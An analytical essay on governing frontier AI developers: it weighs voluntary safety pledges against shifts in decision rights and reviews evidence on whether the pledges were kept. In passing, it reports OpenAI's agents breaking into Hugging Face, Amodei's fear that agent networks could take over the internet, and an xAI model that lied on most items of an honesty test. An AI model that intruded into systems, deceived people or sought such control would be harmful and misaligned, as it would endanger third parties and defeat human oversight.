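# Safety pledges or changes in who decides: which governs AI developers better

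## What counts as a pledge and what counts as a change in who decides

AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their managers decide how large a model to build, which dangers to test it for, when to release it and to whom. Bad decisions can hurt people who own no shares in the company and have no seat on its board. Governments, campaigners and some of the developers themselves have tried to make these decisions more careful, roughly in two ways. One is a safety pledge, a public promise that the company's managers stay in charge of keeping. The other is a change in who decides, which gives somebody besides the managers the power to choose directors, stop a release, inspect the work or go to court.

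From here on, a safety pledge means a public promise about safety that no court or outside body can enforce as a promise, and that does not change who controls the company. The qualifier "as a promise" is needed because a regulator may be able to punish a company for deceiving customers or investors about its safety work, though openly withdrawing a pledge is not deception.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is a clear example of a pledge. It lists eight commitments by leading AI companies, including having internal and external testers attack new models to find faults (red-teaming), protecting unreleased models from theft, and publishing reports on what each significant new model can and cannot do. The commitments are voluntary, and the companies meant them to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. If a company's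 testers found something alarming, the company was supposed to report it as far as it responsibly could, but it still decided whether to release the model.

A decision right is the recognised power to make, approve or block a particular decision. The power is recognised if it rests on something the company's people accept as binding, usually a charter, a contract or a statute. An adviser whom the chief executive happens to listen to therefore holds no decision right. It always matters which decision the right covers. The right to publish a report on a model and the right to keep that model off the market are both decision rights, but managers would not fear them equally.

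### Enforcement and control are separate questions

Arguments about AI governance often conflate two questions, whether anyone outside management can enforce a measure and whether the measure moves a decision away from managers. People who call a promise "toothless" tend to mean that the answer to both is no, while people who ask for "binding" rules tend to assume that both answers will be yes.

Whether a commitment is legally enforceable is a separate question from whether it changes who decides. A bank that lends to a company may write a limit on further borrowing into the contract. The bank can sue if the company exceeds the limit, but the managers still make all the decisions within it. A founder may let a trusted colleague veto every large purchase for years on the basis of an informal promise. This does change who decides, even though the colleague would have no case in court if the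 founder took the veto back.

An enforceable rule limits what managers may choose, while a transfer of control changes who chooses. Its drafters' foresight limits how well a rule works. A person with a veto can respond to something no drafter foresaw, but may also use the veto badly or never use it.

### The four steps of a corporate decision

"Moving a decision" is still too coarse, because a decision in a large organisation passes through several hands. The economists Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divided it into four steps:

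- initiation, in which somebody proposes a course of action;
- ratification, in which somebody approves or rejects the proposal;
- implementation, in which people carry it out;
- monitoring, in which somebody measures how the decision-makers performed and rewards or penalises them accordingly.

They call proposing and carrying out decisions "decision management", since the same people usually do both, and approving and monitoring them "decision control". They claim that when the people who run organisations do not bear most of the financial consequences of their own decisions, the organisations that survive are those that separate management from control, so that no one person has exclusive say over both for the same decision. They point to large corporations, big professional partnerships, mutual funds and nonprofits, which always have some form of board at the top with power to hire, fire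 and pay the senior managers and to ratify and monitor the important decisions.

The powers that reformers want over AI developers don't match these steps neatly. The power to stop a release is a share of the approval step. Inspection is often only half of monitoring, because an inspector may measure performance without being able to reward or penalize it. A court usually gets involved after the company has carried out the decision. The power to choose directors doesn't apply to any particular model, but it determines who will approve decisions and who can dismiss the chief executive. In every case managers still do the proposing, so they choose which models come up for approval and in what form.

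Fama and Jensen want to explain how organisations protect their "residual claimants", the people who receive whatever is left after the organisation makes its fixed payments. In a company, these are the shareholders. A board could check its managers faithfully on the shareholders' behalf and still approve a release that is profitable for shareholders and dangerous for everyone else. Separating approval from proposal therefore protects outsiders from unsafe releases only if the approvers answer to those outsiders or care about them.

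Fama and Jensen also don't expect boards to be very independent of management. They think it natural for a company's own managers to be the most influential directors, since they know the business, and for managers to nominate the outside directors when the system is working well. They expect the threat of a takeover and outside directors' concern for their reputations to keep such a board honest. Those pressures, too, work mainly for shareholders.

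### Formal and real authority

Knowledge of the business also explains why a board can hold a power on paper but not in practice. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gave the standard account. It distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide under a charter, contract or law, from real authority, which is effective control over what happens. One of its examples is the annual report, which directors have to approve. If they take no interest in the report until it reaches them, they have no time to look into anything and usually have to approve it without scrutiny. The directors then have formal authority over the report, but the managers who wrote it have real authority.

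The argument starts from the assumption that nobody can describe future projects well enough to write a contract about them, so a contract can settle only who will choose. (This fits AI development rather well, since nobody can list the dangers of a model that does not exist yet.) Managers then search for a project and recommend one, and the board separately decides how much effort to spend on informing itself. A board that has informed itself picks what it likes best and overrules the managers if need be. A board that knows nothing approves the managers' proposal, because on average that proposal does the board some good and a blind choice of its own might be much worse. Aghion and Tirole write the board's expected gain as

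E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where E is the chance that the board learns what it needs to know, e is the chance that the managers do, B is the value to the board of its own favourite project, α is the fraction of that value which it can expect from the managers' favourite, and g(E) is the board's cost of finding out. The middle term is the managers' real authority: with probability (1 − E)·e, they alone know enough, and their choice goes through.

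A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the managers are informed 90% of the time and the board 10% of the time. The board then makes its own choice in 10% of cases, approves the managers' recommendation in 81%, and does nothing in the remaining 9%. Suppose also that the two sides favour the same project 70% of the time and that, when they differ, the managers' favourite is worth nothing to the board. The board will then approve a project that is worthless to it in about 24% of all cases, even though it keeps all its formal power. If the board gets its own experts and becomes informed half the time, that figure falls to between 13% and 14% without any change to the charter.

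The calculation holds the managers' effort fixed, but Aghion and Tirole let it vary. The more often a board overrules its managers, the less the managers gain from looking for good projects, and the less effort they put into it. They may also tell the board less because they fear what a well-informed board would do, most likely when the two sides want very different things. This is a problem for proposals to put a sceptical safety committee over an ambitious management. In the same analysis, managers gain real authority when the board has too much to oversee, when several overseers must agree before they can intervene, and when a decision is urgent, as decisions often will be for developers racing to release models.

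In the basic model, each side's favourite project does the other side at least some good, so an ignorant board does best to approve it. This assumption fits safety less well. An overseer who thinks an unexamined AI model would on average do more harm than good should refuse its release until somebody shows otherwise. Ignorance then leads to refusal, provided the overseer can stand by it, rather than the automatic approval that the basic model predicts. Much therefore depends on whether a release goes ahead or waits when the overseer cannot tell whether it would do net harm.

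Real authority also has sources other than information. Aghion and Tirole note in passing that who prevails may depend on bargaining power and on an organisation's wish to keep key staff. Training an AI model takes enormous sums of money and a small number of sought-after researchers, so a threat by funders to withdraw or by researchers to quit can matter more than a clause in a charter.

### Who holds power in an ordinary company

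Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so its law is a fair guide to how such companies are usually governed. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a board of directors manages the company's business or directs the people who do, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. The bylaws or the board determine how the company picks its officers, including the chief executive. Shareholders with a majority of the votes can normally remove directors, with or without a reason. According to Fama and Jensen, shareholders also usually vote on mergers, new share issues and the choice of auditor.

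Shareholders formally have power over directors, and directors over the chief executive, but in practice power often runs the other way. Marks (1999), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control*, describes shareholders of publicly held companies as having little or no direct control over management decisions. Scholars generally attribute this to the difficulty of coordinating thousands of small shareholders. Aghion and Tirole add that top executives may dominate the board. Delaware law does not prevent this. It fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's own officers, which is sensible for most purposes but gives directors little legal reason to seek a second opinion.

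The same law already provides ways to change who decides. A charter may let the holders of one class of shares elect one or more directors, and only those holders then vote on removing such a director without cause. A board may also delegate nearly all of its powers to a committee of its members, but in companies formed since mid-1996 the committee cannot change the bylaws. These provisions alone can do much of what is needed to put part of an AI developer outside its managers' control.

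Becoming a public benefit corporation is a different kind of change, and people often overestimate it. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter defines such a corporation as a for-profit company whose charter names one or more public benefits. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefits. At least every two years, the company must send its shareholders a statement of how well it has promoted the public benefits and the interests of the people affected.

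The duty is real but weak. Directors satisfy it with any informed and disinterested decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. The public benefit does not make them owe any duty to the people it is meant to help. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, and only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a company listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. For a company worth $500 billion, the threshold is $10 billion of stock before it lists and $2 million afterward.

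The form mainly protects directors who already want to give up some profit for safety. It does little to compel directors who don't, and the same people still choose the board.

### Seven cases on two axes

The table classifies seven measures by enforcement and control. It covers only formal authority, and each measure could belong elsewhere in a table of real authority.

| | Managers keep the decision | Somebody else gains a decision |
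|---|---|---|
| **No outside body can enforce it** | A developer's own safety framework; the White House commitments of 2023 | An embedded evaluator who may publish but not block; a voluntary accord that promises a new board committee |
| **A court or outside body can enforce it** | A law that makes a developer follow its own framework | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust; OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee |

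A safety framework is a developer's own published policy that names dangerous capabilities and the safeguards to have in place when a model reaches them. It can be far more exact than the 2023 commitments, but it shares a cell with them because the company can rewrite it. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's committee are in the opposite corner. The trustees of Anthropic's trust have no financial stake and elect a majority of the directors. OpenAI's committee belongs to the board of its nonprofit and can require the company to halt a release. Powers like these are usually set out in charters, bylaws and formal agreements, the kind of document that a court will read and apply. It is harder to say who would have standing to sue, and "can enforce" in that cell does not mean that any worried citizen could.

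An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the developer with access to its models, data and staff. This role is hard to classify because the evaluator gains the power to decide what to tell the public but no say over the release. Its placement here also assumes that the company invited the evaluator. A contract with a guaranteed term would give the evaluator grounds to sue, and a statute requiring access would move the case down a row.

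Pledges and control can vary separately, which is why the top right and bottom left cells are not empty. A law that makes a developer follow its own framework puts a penalty behind the promise without changing who writes it. This is more than a pledge because the state can punish a breach, but it isn't a transfer of control because the managers still set the standard. A court can decide whether the company did what it said, but the company chose the text the court applies. Managers who expect penalties for breaking a precise promise also have a reason to write a vaguer one.

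The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed in September 2026, fails to fit for the opposite reason. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its contents as voluntary commitments. One of them is to designate an independent board committee. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the committee is to oversee the company's safety controls, hear from internal teams and outside auditors, and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

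The accord promises to move part of the monitoring from managers to a board committee, but nobody can compel a company to keep that promise. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House later said that the companies "will aim to" have such a committee meet by 31 January 2027. How much control the committee gets would depend on details that each company settles for itself. In a Delaware company, a committee has whatever powers the board's resolution or the bylaws give it, and a board that can set up a committee by resolution can ordinarily dissolve it the same way. The accord was therefore a pledge when it was signed, though it may become a change in who decides at some of the six companies.

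### Three questions for every case

Since the label on a measure says so little about its effect, the cases in later sections face the same three questions.

When a developer holds back a model, the press release will often name a committee or a policy as the decider, but somebody had to read the policy and choose to act on it. It matters whether that person was a manager who could have chosen otherwise or an outsider whom the managers could not overrule. The four steps help identify who decided, because the body that formally approved a decision may have seen only the one option that managers put in front of it.

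A company that keeps a promise when doing so requires no sacrifice has shown very little about what it would do under pressure. A decision is better evidence if it led to lost revenue, a delay that let a rival get ahead, money and computing power spent on safeguards, or the departure of staff who disagreed. Even then, the decision doesn't show whether the company acted because of the pledge or because of who had the right to decide.

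A developer that postpones a release and credits its safety framework might have postponed it anyway because it was short of computing capacity or afraid of a lawsuit. One can estimate what would have happened without the framework by looking at what the company had planned beforehand, what its rivals did with similar models at the time, and what insiders later reported, but the answer will usually be a probability.

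Asking this last question also helps avoid the opposite mistake. A committee that has never blocked a release may be a rubber stamp, or it may be so credible that managers no longer propose anything it would refuse. Counting vetoes can't distinguish the two cases. That requires evidence about what managers considered and dropped before the committee met.

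## How a non-binding pledge can change what a company does

A safety pledge leaves a company's managers in charge, so it can work only by changing what they stand to gain or lose from a decision. For that to happen, someone has to notice whether the company keeps the pledge and be able to create problems for the company if it doesn't.

### Four ways a promise can affect conduct

A non-binding pledge influences a company most directly through its reputation. If the company breaks it, staff can quit, customers can buy from a competitor, and governments can write stricter rules. Researchers who are hard to replace probably have the most leverage.

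In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. By his account, once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice, and he sometimes sees the same effect with customers and the media. Amodei is reporting first-hand, but he has an interest in the claim being true, and he refers only to a "practice X" without naming one. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz worries that people who want a job at Anthropic will cite its safety practices to fit in, whether or not they care about them. The effect on competitors would last as long as they believed the candidates.

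Staff can also resign and criticize the company publicly, and a company that advertises its caution has more to lose from this than one that never promised anything. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic before his stock options vested and wrote in September 2026 that neither company was acting responsibly. Kim reports in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that his posts drew more than 100 million views.

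A published promise also gives competitors something definite to copy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September essay that preceded *Part 2*, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that OpenAI would do the same. A competitor that refuses to match a promise may look worse to recruits and customers. If every company matches it, keeping the promise puts none of them at a disadvantage.

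Companies may match only the promises that are easy to keep, though. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also backed the direction of Amodei's essay. Yet Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account hostile to Amodei's plan, counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. Google hadn't promised to delay any of them.

Promises also create budgets and teams. Somebody has to run the tests or secure the servers, and once a company has hired those people, it has already paid part of the cost of keeping the promise. The team also knows whether the company is keeping its word, and its members have professional reasons to object if it isn't. Reuters reports that the companies that signed the White House accord agreed to each have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of their models by the end of 2026. La Nación's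 *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic has moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to security and alignment (making models behave as intended), and that the company says it has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

A pledge may not be the reason for spending of this kind. Business Today reported that OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects for a security sprint, and connected the sprint with a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI might have responded to the break-in the same way if it had never made a pledge.

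The last way is slower. A company's own practice can give legislators the workable wording they need to regulate a new technology. Amodei had this in mind in January 2026, when he favoured starting with laws that would require every frontier AI company to engage in transparency practices (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In November he presented several of Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards following a law that he wants Congress to pass. One is a 14-day wait before a new model may help with capabilities research on its successors, which he wants the law to extend to 60 to 90 days.

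A company that already follows a practice loses little when the law requires it and may gain if the law burdens competitors more. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large developers can absorb fixed costs that small ones cannot. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story that quotes Sacks, reported no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay.

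### When breaking a pledge pays

Suppose that managers care only about money and are deciding whether to break a promise in secret. Let G be the gain from breaking it, p the chance that somebody finds out, and L the loss if they do. The company keeps its promise when

p × L ≥ G

The left side is the expected loss from a breach. Economists apply the same reasoning to fines and crime. The figures below are invented.

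| Situation | G | p | L | p × L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders see little | $600 million | 0.3 | $1 billion | $300 million | The company breaks the pledge |
| Outsiders see a lot | $600 million | 0.8 | $1 billion | $800 million | The company keeps it |
| Outsiders see a lot, and a rival launches | $900 million | 0.8 | $1 billion | $800 million | The company breaks it |

In the second row, better scrutiny leads the company to keep its pledge. In the third, the rival's launch leads the company to break it, even though the pledge and the scrutiny are the same as in the second row. The company keeps its pledge only when p is at least G divided by L, and the launch raises that threshold from 0.6 to 0.9.

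Each of the four channels affects at least one of L, p and G. Reputation with staff, customers and governments makes up most of L. A team dedicated to the promise raises p, because more people would know about a breach, and lowers G, because the company saves less by abandoning work it has already paid for. When competitors match the promise, G falls because they take less business from the company that holds back. A law that adopted the promise's wording would add a penalty to L.

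L also depends on what other companies do, because an angry customer or researcher needs somewhere better to go. If every developer breaks a similar promise in the same month, each may lose very little.

Real managers care about more than money. Those who believe a model could kill people may hold it back even when, according to the condition, they should release it. The condition helps estimate how much a pledge adds when managers lose this concern or less concerned people replace them.

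### The case against relying on pledges

Critics of pledges can combine three premises:

1. Competition raises the gain from breaking a pledge just when the risk is highest.
2. Outsiders cannot see breaches.
3. The company can rewrite its promise.

They conclude that pledges will fail when the public most needs them.

The main reason to believe the first premise is that the abilities that make a model dangerous also tend to make it valuable. A model that finds software flaws is useful to both defenders and attackers of computer systems. A model that can help design its successor may give its owner a growing lead. Amodei himself writes that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" and make the risks more acute.

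One reply is that L also rises with the danger, since a company that caused a disaster after breaking its word might not survive. I don't put much weight on this, because managers who release a model have usually persuaded themselves that it is safe, so they don't expect a disaster.

Anthropic provided a better example in late 2026, when it put off the first large stage of training its next model from November to January. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Amodei announced the delay less than two weeks after the company's stock-market debut, denied that any incident had prompted it, and said it would last longer if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January. Freedom Bunker quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

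So companies do not always give in to competition. But the managers made this decision and could reverse it, and the company was one of the leaders, so it was in a better position to wait. It is also unclear how much the delay cost. Anthropic's shares were up by more than 8% on the day of the announcement, though one day's price can move for many reasons. In September, Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, had pointed out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale itself. This case does not refute the first premise for a delay of a year, or for a company that is falling behind.

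The second premise is too strong, because employees sometimes talk to reporters. Axios learned in November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and Amodei confirmed some of Axios's reporting in his essay. A breach is also more likely to be discovered as time passes. If the chance of discovery is an independent 30% each year, the chance of discovery within three years is about 66%, which is enough to deter the company in the first row of the table, although the model would have been on sale for a long time by then.

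Leaks reveal alarm inside a company better than they reveal whether a test was thorough. Some promises are also too vague for anyone to tell when they have been broken. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier of AI capability. If he is right, even an evaluator working inside the company would struggle to say whether it had kept a promise to "pace" that frontier.

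Greater visibility alone would not be enough. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks, but Karpf objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them. Evaluators raise p, the chance that a broken promise is discovered, but may do little to raise L, the company's loss if it is. If L were only $100 million, a company that stood to gain $600 million by breaking a promise would still profit from breaking it, even if discovery were certain.

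The third premise is the hardest to answer because a company that wants to escape its promise can amend it openly, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. Everybody can see the amendment and think less of the company for it, but openness makes the offence smaller. The company has lied to nobody and can offer reasons, some of which may be good.

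An open rewrite of the pledge costs the company an amount W. The pledge now holds only if G is no greater than p × L and no greater than W. In the second row of the table, secret cheating doesn't pay, but if an open rewrite would cost only $500 million, the company will rewrite the pledge and collect its $600 million. More scrutiny cannot prevent this, since the company is hiding nothing.

The critics' conclusion therefore doesn't depend on the second premise. If pressure is greatest when the danger is greatest, and a company loses little by rewriting its pledge, then even a perfectly transparent company can still abandon the pledge at the worst moment. To resist the argument, defenders of pledges have to show that a company loses a lot by rewriting its pledge or that something can keep G low. The argument still leaves much room for pledges to be useful at other times, when the stakes are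 lower and a company's reputation is worth more than the next few weeks of sales.

### Promises to hold back if others do

Since competition drives G up, a company might promise to slow down if its competitors do too. Anthropic's research institute nearly did this in June 2026, though its wording was closer to a forecast than a promise: "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

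Anthropic's institute argued that if one developer paused alone, the lead would pass to another company, the wider deliberation the institute thinks is missing would still not happen, and the least cautious developers might catch up. Felstead, a specialist in antitrust and AI policy, calls this a collective-action problem. All the developers might be better off holding back together, but each thinks it should carry on, perhaps because it believes it is the most careful. His example is the 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called for a six-month pause in training. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused.

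A conditional promise removes the fear of being the only one to stop. In the invented example, it would keep G at $600 million by preventing the launch that raised it to $900 million. But a company that breaks the promise while everyone else waits has the market to itself, which could be worth more than $900 million. This gain is limited because the others will resume as soon as they notice. So p affects both the damage to the company's reputation and how soon its head start ends.

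A conditional promise is weak because nobody can break it until the condition is met. A company may offer to stop if its competitors do because it is confident that they won't. The offer is better evidence that the company means it if the company spends money on ways to check compliance, or says in advance what would meet the condition. Anthropic's institute acknowledged that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", and settling those terms is most of the work of arranging one.

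#### Amodei's case for coordination

Amodei's September essay argues more broadly for moving together. He writes that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, because AI systems increasingly help build their successors, and that safety work can't keep up. He also cites the attack on Hugging Face. He fears that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similarly bad aims could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the whole internet.

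He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. Now that researchers have models worth studying, he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He adds that if the companies coordinate, they can have this time without giving up commercial advantage or America's lead.

The plan has three steps, and Anthropic promised only the first unconditionally. In that step, embedded evaluators would let each company check that the others were keeping to a common pace. In the second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes one possible agreement, under which a model that showed a certain capability, such as breaking into software on its own, would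 need certain safety certificates before further development or release. The companies might also limit the computing power they use in training or the use of AI to improve AI. The third step is to seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's.

The argument has an advantage over a general appeal for restraint, because its first step supplies some of the verification that its second needs. It is weaker on what happens to a developer that declines to join. Amodei acknowledges this weakness. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes him as saying that regulation is the most effective method because it also covers companies unwilling to cooperate voluntarily.

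The other chief executives responded quickly, but it is less clear what they agreed to. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, neither Altman nor Elon Musk ("Dario is right") fully endorsed the plan in his reply.

Altman has since asked repeatedly for shared standards. On 23 September he told the United Nations Security Council that common standards for testing, risk assessment and human oversight would let countries compare evidence and verify compliance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). In November, according to Business Today, he argued that companies should not operate without enough understanding of one another's practices. Such standards would raise p and make it possible to tell whether a condition such as "if others do" had been met. Altman also told the Council that OpenAI had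 slowed down on its own before and would do so again. He gave no date or trigger for this in the reported remarks, so it would be hard to tell if he had broken the promise.

#### The legal obstacle

Even companies willing to make the agreement may be legally unable to. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, and courts ordinarily condemn a pact between competitors to limit output without hearing any justification for it. Felstead points out that a coordinated pause has this form, and that the features needed to make it work, such as firm commitments, notification, verification and consequences for defectors, would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed. Each company may lawfully decide on its own to pause, but Anthropic thinks a lone pause would achieve little.

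In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let an association of engineers defend a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition endangered public safety. A court might treat AI more leniently because the possible harm is so great, but a developer's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation and triple damages.

In his essay, Amodei asks for government mediation or an antitrust waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, and The American Conservative expects a cartel that would protect Anthropic and other large developers. An agreement could well reduce risk and raise profits at once, so these suspicions don't refute the safety argument, but they are a reason not to let the companies write the terms. Felstead prefers a statute that requires developers to stop at specified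 capability thresholds, because companies that obey the law are not conspiring. The statute would also replace the conditional promise with a legal duty.

By November, Amodei had moved in the same direction and wanted Congress to consider giving the government authority to block training or releases. He wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

### What pledges do better than laws

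One clear advantage of pledges over laws is speed. On a single Saturday, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes all day to say hello to another tree. Felstead cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that the length of software tasks AI can complete on its own doubles about every four months. At that rate, if a bill took a year to pass, models could handle tasks eight times as long by the time it passed as when it was drafted.

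Developers also know things that legislators don't, such as how a new model is used in its first two weeks. That knowledge makes it easier to distinguish safety research, which the 14-day wait exempts, from other work. By trying the wait, Anthropic can learn whether two weeks gives its researchers enough time to study a model, and whether staff relabel ordinary work as safety work. Congress could then draw on that experience when choosing between 14 days and 90.

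A company can also correct a bad promise quickly, while a statute may keep a bad rule in force for years after everyone involved has stopped thinking it works. This matters because early safety rules will contain mistakes, including tests that measure the wrong thing and expensive safeguards that protect nobody.

Easy revision also makes the critics' third premise strong. A company could keep much of the benefit of easy revision by tightening its promises at once but giving several months' public notice before loosening them. The notice would itself be only a promise, but it would give staff and customers time to object before the decision took effect. A company that skipped it to match a rival's launch would also find it harder to describe the change as a routine update.

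## Whether AI developers have kept their safety pledges

AI developers have kept many of their less demanding safety pledges, though often late. They have done worse on promises that would take computing power away from products. Anthropic withdrew the best-known promise to stop before the company had to either keep it or break it.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked the 2023 commitments company by company. Using the original wording, they split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Sixteen companies had signed, giving 480 company-indicator pairs.

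Two of the researchers independently scored every pair, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got the point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and otherwise got nothing. All four researchers then settled the disagreements.

The average score was 52% according to the published abstract. (An earlier version gives 53%, and the 16 company scores listed in the paper average 52.5%.)

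| Signed | Scores |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Adobe 37%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% |

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to run it. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and none met all three. The companies averaged 34% on the commitment on bounties for outsiders who find faults. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

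The highest score was 92%, for watermarking and other ways of marking AI-generated sound and images. It was this high partly because eight of the 16 companies had no models that produce sound or images and received full marks for that reason. Excluding those eight from this commitment would lower the overall average to about 49%.

### What public evidence cannot show

A company could score zero without breaking its promise, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security might say little about it to avoid helping thieves, and Wang and colleagues would still have had to give it no points. The 17% for model weights is therefore a better measure of disclosure than of security.

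A point doesn't prove compliance either. The researchers excluded leaks and press reports, so a company that claimed to keep a promise but secretly broke it would score as well as one that kept it. They also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

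The scoring also took a good deal of judgement. The two scorers initially agreed on 75.6% of the pairs, compared with about half if they had each tossed a coin. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording, such as the companies' commitment to "empowering trust and safety teams". The researchers looked for a named team with adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Google and Inflection got the point, but the other companies, including OpenAI, the top scorer overall, did not.

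The pledge didn't cover some of the most important decisions, so a company could score 100% and still handle them recklessly. Soon after the announcement, Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies hadn't said how red-teaming results would inform a decision to release a model, or how they would decide whether to publish a model's weights for anyone to download.

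### Newer scorecards

The Future of Life Institute grades AI developers about twice a year. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition, and xAI from a D.

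The panel graded companies against its own idea of good practice, so a low grade isn't evidence of a broken promise. But the Future of Life Institute also tracked withdrawn promises and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds. Between 2024 and 2026, the same four companies reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models.

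Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the panel's members share its concerns. Four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey. One of them, Mistral, told Axios that the method penalises models whose weights anyone can download, because the businesses that use such models can add the safety controls they need. Such a panel may well grade every company harshly, but harsh grading would not explain why four companies removed promises from their own policies. Anyone can check those removals by comparing the old text with the new.

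The Midas Project, a watchdog group, makes such comparisons and also checks new releases against each developer's safety framework. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the group's findings on four developers. The clearest case is xAI, whose August 2025 framework barred it from deploying a model that lies more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%.

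xAI's safety promise was precise enough for outsiders to spot the mismatch without a leak, whereas critics usually complain that such promises are too vague to check. Either xAI knew that it was breaking its rule and must have expected to lose very little by doing so publicly, or it sincerely thought that coding models were exempt, in which case the rule had a gap that nobody outside the company had the authority to close.

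### Promising what a company already does

Even a perfect score would leave open whether a pledge made any difference, since a company may promise only what it already does.

Wang and colleagues found some signs that companies' scores may partly reflect what they would have done without the pledges. The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, while those that signed in September averaged less than 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so the researchers suspect that the first group's existing business practices fitted the commitments better. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they have to do anyway to sell them. Every company also got a point for joining an information-sharing forum, because all of them belonged to the same government-run consortium.

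The study included no scores from before July 2023 and none for comparable companies that refused to sign, so it can't separate the effect of the pledge from the effect of which companies signed and what they agreed to. The low scores may be more revealing than the high ones, because programmes to catch insider threats and rewards for people who find faults would have been new work for many of the signatories. The pledge had the most room to change conduct in these areas, but there is little public sign that it did.

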